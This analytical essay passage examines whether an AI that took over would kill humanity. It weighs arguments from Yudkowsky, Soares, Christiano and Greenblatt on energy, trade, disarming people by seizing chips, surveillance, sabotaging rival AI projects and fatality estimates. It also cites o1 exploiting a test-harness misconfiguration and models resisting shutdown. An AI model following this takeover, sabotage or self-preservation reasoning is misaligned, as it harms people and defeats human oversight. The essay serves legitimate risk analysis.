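Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and sends the same amount back into space as heat. People use about 20 terawatts. If industry released another 1,200 terawatts of heat, equal to 1 per cent of the absorbed sunlight, the planet would have to warm by about 0.7°C to radiate it away, before counting the effects of melting ice and extra water vapour.

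That is 60 times today's energy use, or about six doublings. The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about a year. If its energy use grew as fast and started from today's level, it would pass 1,200 terawatts in six years. Once the oceans had warmed too, the extra heat after ten years of growth would warm Earth by about 10°C, and the extra heat after twelve years would warm it by more than 30°C.

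These sums apply to power from nuclear reactors, or from collectors in space that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would need land. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, 1,200 terawatts would take 30 million square kilometres, about the size of Africa. Doubling the power twice more would take up most of the land on Earth.

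The heat would eventually give the AI a reason to move its industry into space. But chips can work at temperatures well above 60°C, while a few hours of humid heat at much lower temperatures can kill a healthy person, so the AI's need to keep its hardware cool would not keep Earth liveable. Pollution is a similar problem. The AI would have no need to filter its factories' emissions if nobody had to breathe the air nearby, and it might well prefer air with less oxygen because oxygen causes rust.

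Soares also argues in his post that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the living world, as long as plants and animals held more energy than it took to collect them. From memory, he puts the energy in a square metre of the living world at about ten times what a square metre of sunlight supplies in a day. Even if that figure held across the whole globe, the Sun would emit the same total in less than a thousandth of a second. Christiano calls this gain a rounding error, and he seems right for an AI that already has collectors around the Sun. The gain might matter more to an AI that was still short of power, since it could burn wood without first launching anything into space.

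So the value of Earth's sunlight is a poor measure of what an AI would lose by sparing people in the early years. It would mostly lose time, and Greenblatt has tried to estimate how much.

### Why trade doesn't protect the weaker side

Some people hope that an AI would let humans keep Earth because both sides would gain from trade. They often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. It explains how two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

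Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI essay has two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that make hot dogs and buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either amount. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns), and Sylvania needs 50.

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is larger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Suppose Freedonia works 25 hours to make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania works 45 hours to make 45 hot dogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country has as much to eat as it did before trading, but Freedonia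 works 1 hour less and Sylvania 5 hours less.

All of this compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia 10 hours of work and that seizing them would take 3 hours of fighting. Freedonia would gain 7 hours by conquest and only 1 by trade. Yudkowsky mentions the European settlers who took land from Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

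The example also assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive whatever they earn. Horses were still useful for some jobs after the car arrived, but their owners sent many of them to slaughter because the work no longer paid for their hay. The same could happen to people. If an AI could do a person's job on 10 watts of electricity, no employer would gain by paying the person more than the value of 10 watts. The person needs 100 watts of food, so they would starve on that wage even though there would still be a gain from trade.

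The Burmese kings were short of workers, but an AI that can copy itself could have as many workers as its chips and power could run. It would be short of the land and energy that people were using. *Its Favorite Things*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. An AI that wanted a trading partner could probably build a better one from the same materials.

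A commenter on the essay offered a stronger argument for peaceful trade, which holds even if human labour is worth little. Workers trade with billionaires, and countries with almost no army trade with great powers, because each side usually loses more by fighting than by making a deal. The commenter argued that AIs would start out within a system of law and property, and that an AI that robbed people would frighten the other AIs. People might then live on rent and dividends. Another commenter replied that the AIs would only have to agree among themselves to stop supporting people who produced nothing. The first commenter doubted that they would single out humans, since some AIs would also be living off property.

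This is a real disagreement about a world with many AIs, none of which can dominate the others. It could be a reason to expect no takeover at all. But after a takeover, the winner could ignore the courts, and if it had no rivals left, it wouldn't have to worry about losing anyone's trust.

### Whether an AI would ever have enough

An AI that was content with a few power stations would have no use for Earth's sunlight, so Yudkowsky has to explain why AIs would want more. He begins with the companies that make them. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Some AIs might be content with little, but others could keep wanting more, just as plenty of people stop working once they have a million dollars but Elon Musk did not.

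He also thinks that training selects for persistence. His evidence is a 2024 test of o1, an OpenAI model that had learned to solve hard problems by reasoning at length. The testers asked it to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag, but the software failed to start. The model searched the test network and found a misconfiguration in the system running the exercise. It used this to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the flag. OpenAI hadn't set out to teach the model this trick, but it had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached the right answer, and those tended to be the ones in which the model tried another route when the first one failed.

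Yudkowsky compares the AI to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn because that is usually how to win. Several people who know game-playing programs disagreed. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, often gave up points near the end of a game it was sure to win. According to a commenter, the professional player Michael Redmond noticed that it might be 2.5 points ahead with 20 moves left and finish half a point ahead, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo was trained to win, with no extra reward for a bigger win. Go programs trained to maximise their lead do fight for every point.

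The Go example shows that an AI can be persistent without always seeking more. AlphaGo was extremely hard to beat, but it didn't try to win by extra points. In the OpenAI test, o1 went to surprising lengths to get the flag, but there is no sign that it sought a second one. Training on harder and harder problems should make AIs better at overcoming obstacles, but we can't infer from that alone whether their goals will be limited.

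But a finite goal might not keep an AI's demand for resources low. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that an AI might complete its task and then use up the world's resources making sure that it had. Suppose an AI wants exactly 1,000 paperclips and is 99.9 per cent certain that it has them. Building a billion more cameras to check might raise that to 99.99 per cent. If nothing else matters to the AI, it has reason to build them. AlphaGo did not have this problem because its games ended and it could not recheck the score.

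Yudkowsky adds that training would probably give an AI a jumble of goals, perhaps a hundred, and that one open-ended goal would be enough to make the AI always want a little more energy. If each of a hundred goals had a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 63 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them.

The same arithmetic applies to AIs. If each of a hundred AIs had a 95 per cent chance of being easily satisfied, there would be only a 0.6 per cent chance that all of them were. This assumes that their chances are independent, which is doubtful when companies copy each other's methods. It also assumes that the easily satisfied AIs would let a greedy one grow. An easily satisfied AI that had already taken over could stop anyone from building a greedier one, and would probably want to.

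### AIs that want less

Companies might be able to make AIs whose demand for resources tails off. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training them to treat each extra dollar as worth less than the last. They suggest aiming for a utility function, a formula for how much an AI values an outcome, of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. However rich the AI becomes, its utility never goes above 1.

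With α at 0.01, a small payment can be enough to stop the AI from rebelling. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and otherwise ends up with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If people offer it $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance they will pay, the offer is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)). This is slightly more than 0.5, so the AI accepts. As a wage, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a low price for the work of a superintelligence.

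Yudkowsky argues that limited ambition is unstable. An AI that wants only a good enough result could get one by building an AI that wants the best possible result, just as a lazy person might happily own a hardworking genie. But Thornley and MacAskill's AI always prefers the option with the highest expected utility, rather than settling for one that is good enough, and it gives little weight to huge rewards. Building an AI that gambled everything on winning the universe would therefore be a bad choice by its own standards. Thornley and MacAskill see no obvious reason why their AI would want to change its preferences, although a real AI could only approximate them.

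Training would have to use small sums, and the resulting caution would have to hold when the whole world was at stake. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this on small open models in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to be cautious in low-stakes gambles, then had it choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and gambles with astronomically high stakes. It cooperated 2 per cent of the time before training, and afterwards about 70 per cent of the time with the best training methods and 39 per cent with the weakest.

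The caution at least partly carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, which is more than many people would have guessed. But a 70 per cent cooperation rate is far from safe. An AI that faced ten independent choices like this would cooperate in all of them less than 3 per cent of the time. The models were also choosing between hypothetical gambles, and none of them had a real opportunity to take over anything. Zhang and colleagues say the method isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

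An approach that takes fewer resources is to give AIs some of what they want. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take very little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them can needlessly turn an AI into an adversary. The post recommends satisfying them only if doing so doesn't make the AI less useful or more ambitious, and as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously.

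Both proposals are mainly ways to prevent a takeover, and they work best on AIs whose takeover attempt might fail. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI almost certain of winning would rebel, because no promise of payment could be as reliable as its victory. They hope that earlier, weaker AIs would take the deal and help make later ones safe.

If an AI with these preferences took over anyway, it would have little use for Earth. For the less cautious version with $1 billion, a second billion would add less than one part in 10⁴³⁰ to its utility, and the sunlight falling on Earth would be worth no more than that. The gain is still above zero, so Yudkowsky's argument holds for an AI that is perfectly indifferent to people. But the gain is so small that almost any other preference, even a very slight like or dislike of people, would decide whether the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

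Such an AI might also keep out of people's way, as divers do with jellyfish. Avoiding a conflict often takes less effort than winning one, and a more capable AI would have more ways to avoid it. It could work in orbit or under a desert. People ignore most living things. Many of those do well enough, but others have lost their forests to people who never considered them. Being ignored by an AI would be safe only if its industry stayed small or far away.

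Modest wants don't guarantee that an AI would leave people alone, because an AI that has enough can still fear losing it. Suppose the same AI believes there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody will take everything it has. Removing that chance would be worth about a millionth of its total utility, far more than a second billion dollars would be. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes the related point that AIs with limited ambitions might take over because doing so had become the most reliable way to secure what they wanted, even if what they wanted took few resources. Yudkowsky's AI in the woods needs only a kilowatt, but it would have good reason to worry about the company that considers it a failure.

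## Soares's argument that humans could build a rival AI

People who have built one superintelligence might build another. Nate Soares gave this as a reason for an AI to kill everyone in *But why would the AI kill us*, his 2023 post about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The argument could apply even to an AI with modest wants, and it could be right even if his other points about energy and sunlight were wrong.

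Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another unless something stops them. People might have no chance against the first AI, but a second superintelligence could threaten it. The first AI could protect itself by making all its machinery strong enough to resist whatever people built next. It could also watch everyone and shut down each attempt, although people would try to outwit the surveillance. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than either, and he asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

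The AI would attack if S was larger than C, even if people lived on worthless land and used no energy that it wanted, so that V was zero. People would not need to control the second AI or give it good values, because an AI that cared nothing for them could be just as dangerous to the first one. Survivors who expected to die anyway might think the risk of building it was worth taking.

Soares may overstate what people could do alone. By the time of a takeover, AIs may have done most of the research that led to it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. But survivors might not have to start from nothing. Companies have published the weights of many AI models, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough chips could use such a model for AI research, so the first AI could not rely on human ignorance to protect it.

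Soares's claim that killing people would be the easiest option is a bigger problem. He compares killing with surveillance and with stronger defences, but he doesn't consider an AI that lets people live and takes away their computer chips.

### Guarding everyone

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* replied that an AI society could provide several superintelligent police for every person. The police would use few resources compared with what it takes to keep the person alive, and far less than a trillionth of the society's total. They could also look after the place where people lived.

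We can check this with invented guards that use 1 kilowatt each, about as much as a small electric heater. Two of them for each of 8 billion people would need

8 billion × 2 × 1 kilowatt = 16 terawatts.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the guards would use about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its output. That is well under a trillionth, as the commenter said. The comparison with people's own needs is less clear, because two guards would use 20 times as much power as one human body but only about a fifth of the sunlight needed to grow that body's food.

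An AI still confined to Earth would find it much harder to power the guards, because they would need 16 terawatts, four-fifths of all the power people use today. It could save most of that power by guarding only experts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced AI research. Two guards for each of 50,000 experts would need 100 megawatts, about as much as a large data centre.

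The table gives the guards' share of the AI's power supply, assuming that the supply starts at today's level and doubles every year.

| The AI's power supply | Share for guarding 8 billion people | Share for guarding 50,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's 20 terawatts | 80 per cent | 1 part in 200,000 |
| After 5 years | 2.5 per cent | 1 part in 6 million |
| After 10 years | 0.08 per cent | 1 part in 200 million |
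| All the Sun's output | 4 parts in 100 trillion | 1 part in 4 billion billion |

Building 16 billion guards would also take about ten years, if the factories in *AI 2027* started at a million robots a month, doubled their output every year and used every robot as a guard.

Soares therefore has a point about the early years. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering all those guards would cost about $7 trillion a year, while a single search of the whole Earth might cost $15 billion. But an AI wouldn't need to give everyone a robot that uses as much power as a heater. Billions of people already carry a phone with a camera and microphone, and an AI could listen through those for much less.

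The AI might find it harder to trust the guards than to power them. Another commenter pointed out that an AI trying to improve itself would have its own alignment problem, since it couldn't be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. It couldn't be sure of superintelligent guards either, so making 16 billion of them to prevent one rival might leave it with more rivals than before. It could instead use exact copies of itself, or simpler machines that only recognise forbidden chips and raise an alarm.

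The commenter who proposed the police also argued that they would only be more of the secure machines that an AI society would already have everywhere. This is a good reply to Soares's point about defences, because an AI would want protection from its own faulty copies and from other AIs whether or not any people were alive. Guarding against people as well would take only a few more resources.

Paul Christiano went further in his reply to Soares. He thinks "even a moderately advanced civilization" could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. For scale, a trillionth of today's world economy is about $100 a year.

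Soares doesn't show how he arrived at either number. His estimate of the resources needed seems reasonable for an AI that has expanded into space, because the hypothetical guards would use less than a trillionth of its power once it controlled about 4 per cent of the Sun's output. The one-in-a-billion chance is hard to check because it depends on how well an AI could foresee every trick that people might try.

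### Taking away the chips

Training a powerful AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which people can't make at home. An AI that took all the large collections of chips could leave people with nearly everything else they own. It would also have plenty of uses for the chips itself.

Two groups have worked out how governments might do something similar to one another. MIRI's draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a ban on building superintelligence. People could still own a few chips, but any linked or shared collection with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger collections and bring them together.

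Scher and colleagues say that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy to find too. They don't know how easy it would be to find one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Electricity use explains much of the difference. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sixteen use up to about 11 kilowatts, which could go unnoticed in a workshop or a large house.

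The other proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released in July 2026. Most people call it Plan A. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and in it the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

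Under Plan A, the two governments would send inspectors to the few factories that make AI chips, so that no new ones went missing. They would trace the existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the team thinks governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the plan, say that about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other.

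The scenario has the equivalent of roughly 200 million H100s in the world at the start of 2029, so the last 1.5 per cent would still be 3 million, worth more than $90 billion at 2025 prices. Alexander says the team calculated that a government secretly training a dangerous AI on the hidden chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage.

Such a project would take so long because AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. AI Futures Project's best guess, given in its list of open questions for *Plan A*, is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AIs do the AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Going from all the world's chips to 1.5 per cent of them is about a 67-fold cut. If the same relationship holds for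 larger cuts, an explosion that would have taken six months would be about 26 times slower and take 13 years.

The team is unsure about that ratio. It gives an 80 per cent chance that a tenfold cut makes the explosion between 3.5 and 8 times slower, which would stretch those six months to between 5 and 22 years. But 1.5 per cent is a pessimistic guess about how much anyone could hide. A commenter on the list quotes the team's supplement on covert projects, which puts the hidden share between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent, with 80 per cent confidence, for a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

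Survivors of an AI takeover would find it much harder than a Chinese ministry to build an AI in secret. They would have no government to protect them, and the AI could search any building, read the chipmakers' records and cut off the electricity. It might also have reliable lie detectors, which AI Futures Project hopes will make secret projects harder to hide. With them, it could question every engineer who had ever installed a chip.

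Survivors also couldn't replace the chips and factories they lost. Scher and colleagues suggest that if all existing chips and chip factories were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That estimate assumes the country has engineers, mines and power stations and is not under attack.

MIRI's researchers share Soares's worry and mention that AIs might kill everyone to stop people from making competing AIs. But the treaty they propose is evidence against his claim that killing would be much easier than surveillance. They think human governments could keep track of the world's AI chips using inspectors and informants, even though the countries being watched would have their own armies and spies. An AI that had already taken over would have better tools than those governments, and the people it watched would be less able to resist.

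The comparison is imperfect because the two proposals aim at different levels of safety. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might fail, and they recommend it because they think the alternative is much worse. An AI that could kill everyone would have a safer option for itself, so it might not accept a plan that was only likely to work.

### How better algorithms help a hidden project

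Chips matter because training takes a huge number of calculations. The time it takes is roughly

time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful calculations per chip per second).

MIRI's draft would forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a little less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to do that many. If training an AI that could threaten a superintelligence took 10²⁸ calculations, ten thousand times as many, the same chips would need 20,000 years.

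A better training algorithm lets an AI reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After eight years at that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 6,600, and the 20,000 years would have become three. A collection of chips that was too small to matter when the AI took over could then be dangerous, even if nobody had added to it.

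Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enormously, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's list uses a rough estimate of a million billion calculations per second. One H100 chip can do almost exactly that many. By that estimate, if software ever became as efficient as the brain, the 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone own could run 16 minds about as capable as a person's. Together they would not be a superintelligence, but they could work on AI research without sleeping.

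This is why Alexander calls steadily improving chips and algorithms one of the main risks of waiting too long. Once somebody could train a dangerous AI on a university department's equipment, no government could be confident that it had found every secret project. An AI that disarmed people would face the same problem and would have to keep lowering the number of chips it let them have.

But the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms came from a large research community with vast amounts of computing power, and survivors would have neither. Readers of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disagree about how much this would slow survivors down. One commenter thinks researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, unless the law stops them from sharing what they know. Another estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on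 large-scale computing.

If the second commenter is right, taking away the chips would also stop most of the research. If progress became ten times slower, the improvement that would have taken 8 years would take 80, giving an AI much longer to find the last hidden chips or wait for them to break.

An AI would have good reason to take the chips rather than leave them with people under inspection, as Plan A does. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would have enough computing power and software for a very fast intelligence explosion. A single secret project might then reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's answer is that governments should destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it breaks down. An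 AI with no interest in human prosperity could avoid the problem by never letting people have those data centres.

### Who could build a rival

Most people could not build a rival AI even if nobody was watching them. Soares writes about humanity as a whole, but the danger comes from people who have chips, electricity and expertise together. S could be very high for a chip factory in Taiwan or a data centre in Virginia, but it would be close to zero for a farming village in the hills of Burma.

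The villagers would need 16 H100s, which would cost half a million dollars, somebody who knew how to use them, and 11 kilowatts of steady power. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about 280 square metres, slightly more than a tennis court, and would be easy to see from an aircraft. After two years of work, the villagers would have an AI weaker than the best models of 2025. An AI that feared rivals would have no reason to use even a small amount of resources to hunt them.

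The danger would be greater if experts fled to the hills with their equipment. A village that hid a few AI researchers would be in the same position as the hypothetical valley that sheltered the rebel prince. But if the AI heard only a rumour of such researchers, it could usually check by counting solar panels.

Remote people could also die from a weapon meant for somebody else. If an AI released a disease to kill engineers in California, the disease would also spread to people who don't understand computers. Isolation would give the Sentinelese some protection, as RAND's researchers found, but hill farmers who went to market every week might have almost no protection. Taking away computer chips is far more selective, because the Sentinelese have none.

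### The first months

The threat from a rival would be greatest just after the first AI became powerful. People would still have their data centres, and other companies would be close to finishing their AIs. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. An AI that had only just overtaken its makers might therefore have only months before somebody built an equally capable one.

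A weak AI would also have the fewest ways to respond. It could not yet make a billion guards or send inspectors to every data centre, and many of the people it feared would be citizens of countries with nuclear weapons. Christiano thinks killing most people is especially plausible as a way for a weak AI to win a conflict. It might kill people when carrying out threats meant to make humans back down, or because it would be hard to be sure people were harmless while they were alive. He expects a very powerful AI to gain only trivial security from killing people.

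So an AI would have the strongest motive to kill at about the time killing everyone was hardest, and while it still depended on human workers. One commenter on Soares's post thinks the first AI that tries to wipe out humanity may fail. A failed attack could kill very many people, but the survivors would then know the threat they faced.

A weak AI might do better to attack the rival projects directly. If only a few companies could build a superintelligence within a year, the AI could break into their computers and secretly sabotage their training runs, or persuade governments to shut the companies down. That would take far less effort and draw less attention than killing 8 billion people. It might not work against a well-guarded military project, though, and an AI that ran out of subtler methods could turn to violence.

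One of the main disagreements between Soares and Christiano is how long this dangerous period would last. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, and suspects that he and Christiano differ on how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could do so within weeks, there might be little time between when it became able to kill everyone and when it no longer needed to. A slower rise would leave several AIs and governments afraid of each other for years, and people would be in danger from all of them.

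In tests, some of today's AI models have resisted being shut down or replaced, but trying to stop people from building any other AI would go much further.

### A small chance of losing everything

An AI deciding whether to kill people would count only the danger that remained after other precautions, because those could remove most of the threat. Suppose an AI's possessions are worth 1 million coins, and without precautions there is a 2 per cent chance that people will build a rival that takes everything. The expected loss, S, is then 20,000 coins. If killing everyone costs 500 coins, an AI that could only kill people or do nothing would kill them.

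If the AI spends 100 coins to take away people's chips, the chance of a rival falls to 1 in 10,000. The remaining risk is an expected loss of another 100 coins, so disarming people costs 200 coins in total, compared with 500 for killing them. The AI would therefore leave them alive even if it didn't care about them.

The result changes if the AI's possessions grow to 1 billion coins and the other numbers stay the same. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything is then an expected loss of 100,000 coins, so killing people for 500 coins is the better choice for the AI. People would be safe from an indifferent AI only if the chance of a rival were below about 1 in 2.5 million.

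Soares's argument is most convincing when the AI has to consider the chance that its guards fail, as well as the resources they use. Christiano's estimates of both are very low. He allows a trillionth of the AI's resources for protection and a billionth for the chance that it fails. Even so, if failure meant losing everything, the expected loss would be a thousand times larger than the resources used for protection, and avoiding that loss could give the AI enough reason to kill people.

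Christiano would probably reply that both of his numbers are upper limits, and that people who seriously inconvenienced an AI would not necessarily destroy it. If they cost the AI 1 per cent of what it had, its expected loss would be 1 part in 100 billion instead of 1 in a billion.

The chance might also fall as the AI grew. A rival that started with a few hidden chips would face an AI that had a head start and nearly all the world's computing power, and that could also use any improvement in algorithms. A reader of Soares's post objected that a superintelligence would be far better than people at building other superintelligences, so it should worry more about AIs it had made itself. Defences against those would also help against anything people built in secret.

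Expanding into space would also limit how much an AI could lose to a rival. Once it had sent probes to other stars at nearly the speed of light, a rival built later on Earth could never catch them. The rival might take over the Solar System, but it could not reach most of what the first AI hoped to gain.

None of this reduces the danger to exactly zero, so a perfectly indifferent AI might still kill people to eliminate it. For an AI that cared a little about people, accepting a risk worth a billionth of its resources would be like today's world economy giving up $100,000 a year.

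## Greenblatt's estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill

An AI that would give up even a billionth of its resources for people might let them live. In his September 2025 notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how likely that is. He expects an AI takeover to kill about 50 per cent of the people then living, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction.

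The 50 per cent is an average over very different outcomes. In a quarter of cases nobody survives. In the rest, about 35 per cent of people die on average, though the toll could range from close to zero to most of humanity. Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes everyone to die within 300 years. His death toll includes people whom an AI alters so much against their will that they are effectively someone else.

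Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and doubts that anyone should act very differently if the chance of extinction were 90 per cent instead of 10. That seems right for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover. The notes are still useful because he directly weighs K, the AI's care for people, against P, what the AI would give up by sparing them.

### What a month's delay would cost

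Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI's expansion. The AI could build at full speed until its factories were able to make shelters, postpone the most harmful work while machines gathered people into them, and then carry on. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

The loss is permanent because the universe is expanding, and every year some distant galaxies move beyond the reach of even the fastest probe. The region within reach has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. A probe that leaves a year late gets about one light-year less far. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost is

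3 × (1 ÷ 16 billion) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 1 part in 5 billion. A month's delay costs about 1 part in 64 billion, which fits Greenblatt's estimate of "well less than one billionth". The gap in the solar collectors that Yudkowsky priced at $77 would take a larger share, but only of one star's light.

Keeping the whole Earth liveable would delay the AI more, since it would have to do more of its early building in space. Greenblatt guesses that the delay would be less than three years and probably less than one. Even a three-year delay would lose the AI only about half a billionth of the resources it could otherwise get. Scanning people's brains and running the scans as software might take as little as a trillionth of those resources.

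Paul Christiano had reached similar figures in his 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us*. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He said the delay might be only hours or days if AI developed as explosively as MIRI's researchers expect. A faster takeover would be safer in that respect, because the AI would need to care even less about people to let them live.

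### Rebuilding the sum

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI cares at least slightly at 85 per cent. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that slight care would not be enough, so the chance that it exists and suffices is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70 per cent. He also gives a 30 per cent chance that the AI cares a lot, meaning that it would give up more than a thousandth of its resources. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15, and the product rises to 72. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

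He doesn't explain how he got the 15 per cent, but it equals the chance that the AI doesn't care at all, and he thinks everyone would die in that case. The other 10 points would then come from cases where the AI cares but saves only some people.

An AI might also want people dead. It could develop a strange preference about humans because they are everywhere in its training data, or it could harm them to carry out a threat against somebody who values them. Greenblatt estimates an 8 per cent chance that such motives lead to many deaths and a 4 per cent chance that they lead to human extinction.

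Finally, killing people might help the AI gain power or keep it. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

If these causes are independent, the chance that people escape extinction is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. That leaves 22 per cent for extinction. Simply adding the three figures gives 24, and Greenblatt says about 25. His expected deaths are then

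0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The 35 per cent is also consistent with his other guesses. They imply that, if humanity avoids extinction, a person has roughly an 84 per cent chance of surviving the expansion, a 97 per cent chance of surviving an AI that wants people dead, and a 79 per cent chance of surviving the takeover. Multiplying these gives a 64 per cent chance of surviving all three, and so a 36 per cent chance of dying.

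The table changes one input at a time. It assumes that the causes are independent and that expansion kills everyone only when the AI doesn't care at all.

| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Slight care is 50 per cent likely, not 85 | 54 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Slight care fails twice as often | 22 per cent | 55 per cent |
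| The AI is twice as likely to want people dead | 26 per cent | 54 per cent |
| The takeover itself is twice as deadly | 27 per cent | 67 per cent |

The chance of extinction depends mainly on whether the AI cares slightly about people. Expected deaths also depend heavily on how violent the takeover is. Even if the AI were certain to care slightly, the same calculation would give a 9 per cent chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 42 per cent of people, because an AI that would accept a month's delay to spare people might still kill them to take over.

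In later comments on his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt raised the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at 25 per cent. If he meant extinction from expansion alone, his total chance of extinction would rise to about 32 per cent and expected deaths to about 57 per cent of humanity.

### Where slight care might come from

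An AI might care about people for its own reasons, or because somebody else pays it to. Greenblatt's later guess was that there is a 35 per cent chance an AI would give up at least a ten-billionth of its resources for its own reasons. He put the chance that payment would be enough at 75 per cent, provided that the AI takes such offers seriously and nobody pays more for something else. If the two are independent, at least one of them works in

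1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84 per cent

of cases, almost exactly the 85 per cent in his notes. He accepts that they aren't really independent.

The AI's own care for people would come from training. Today's AIs learn from large amounts of human writing, and companies then train them to be helpful. Greenblatt thinks this training is reasonably likely to give an AI a weak preference for respecting what living people want, even if companies do no more for safety than their business requires. A commenter on Soares's post described a similar motive, respect for the boundaries of other beings. An AI with that motive would not want to create humans, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those who already exist.

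Christiano supports this by comparing AIs to people. He says most human societies would give up much more than a trillionth of their resources for minor causes, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and can think of many ways it could care slightly about the civilisation that made it. India's treatment of the Sentinelese is a similar case.

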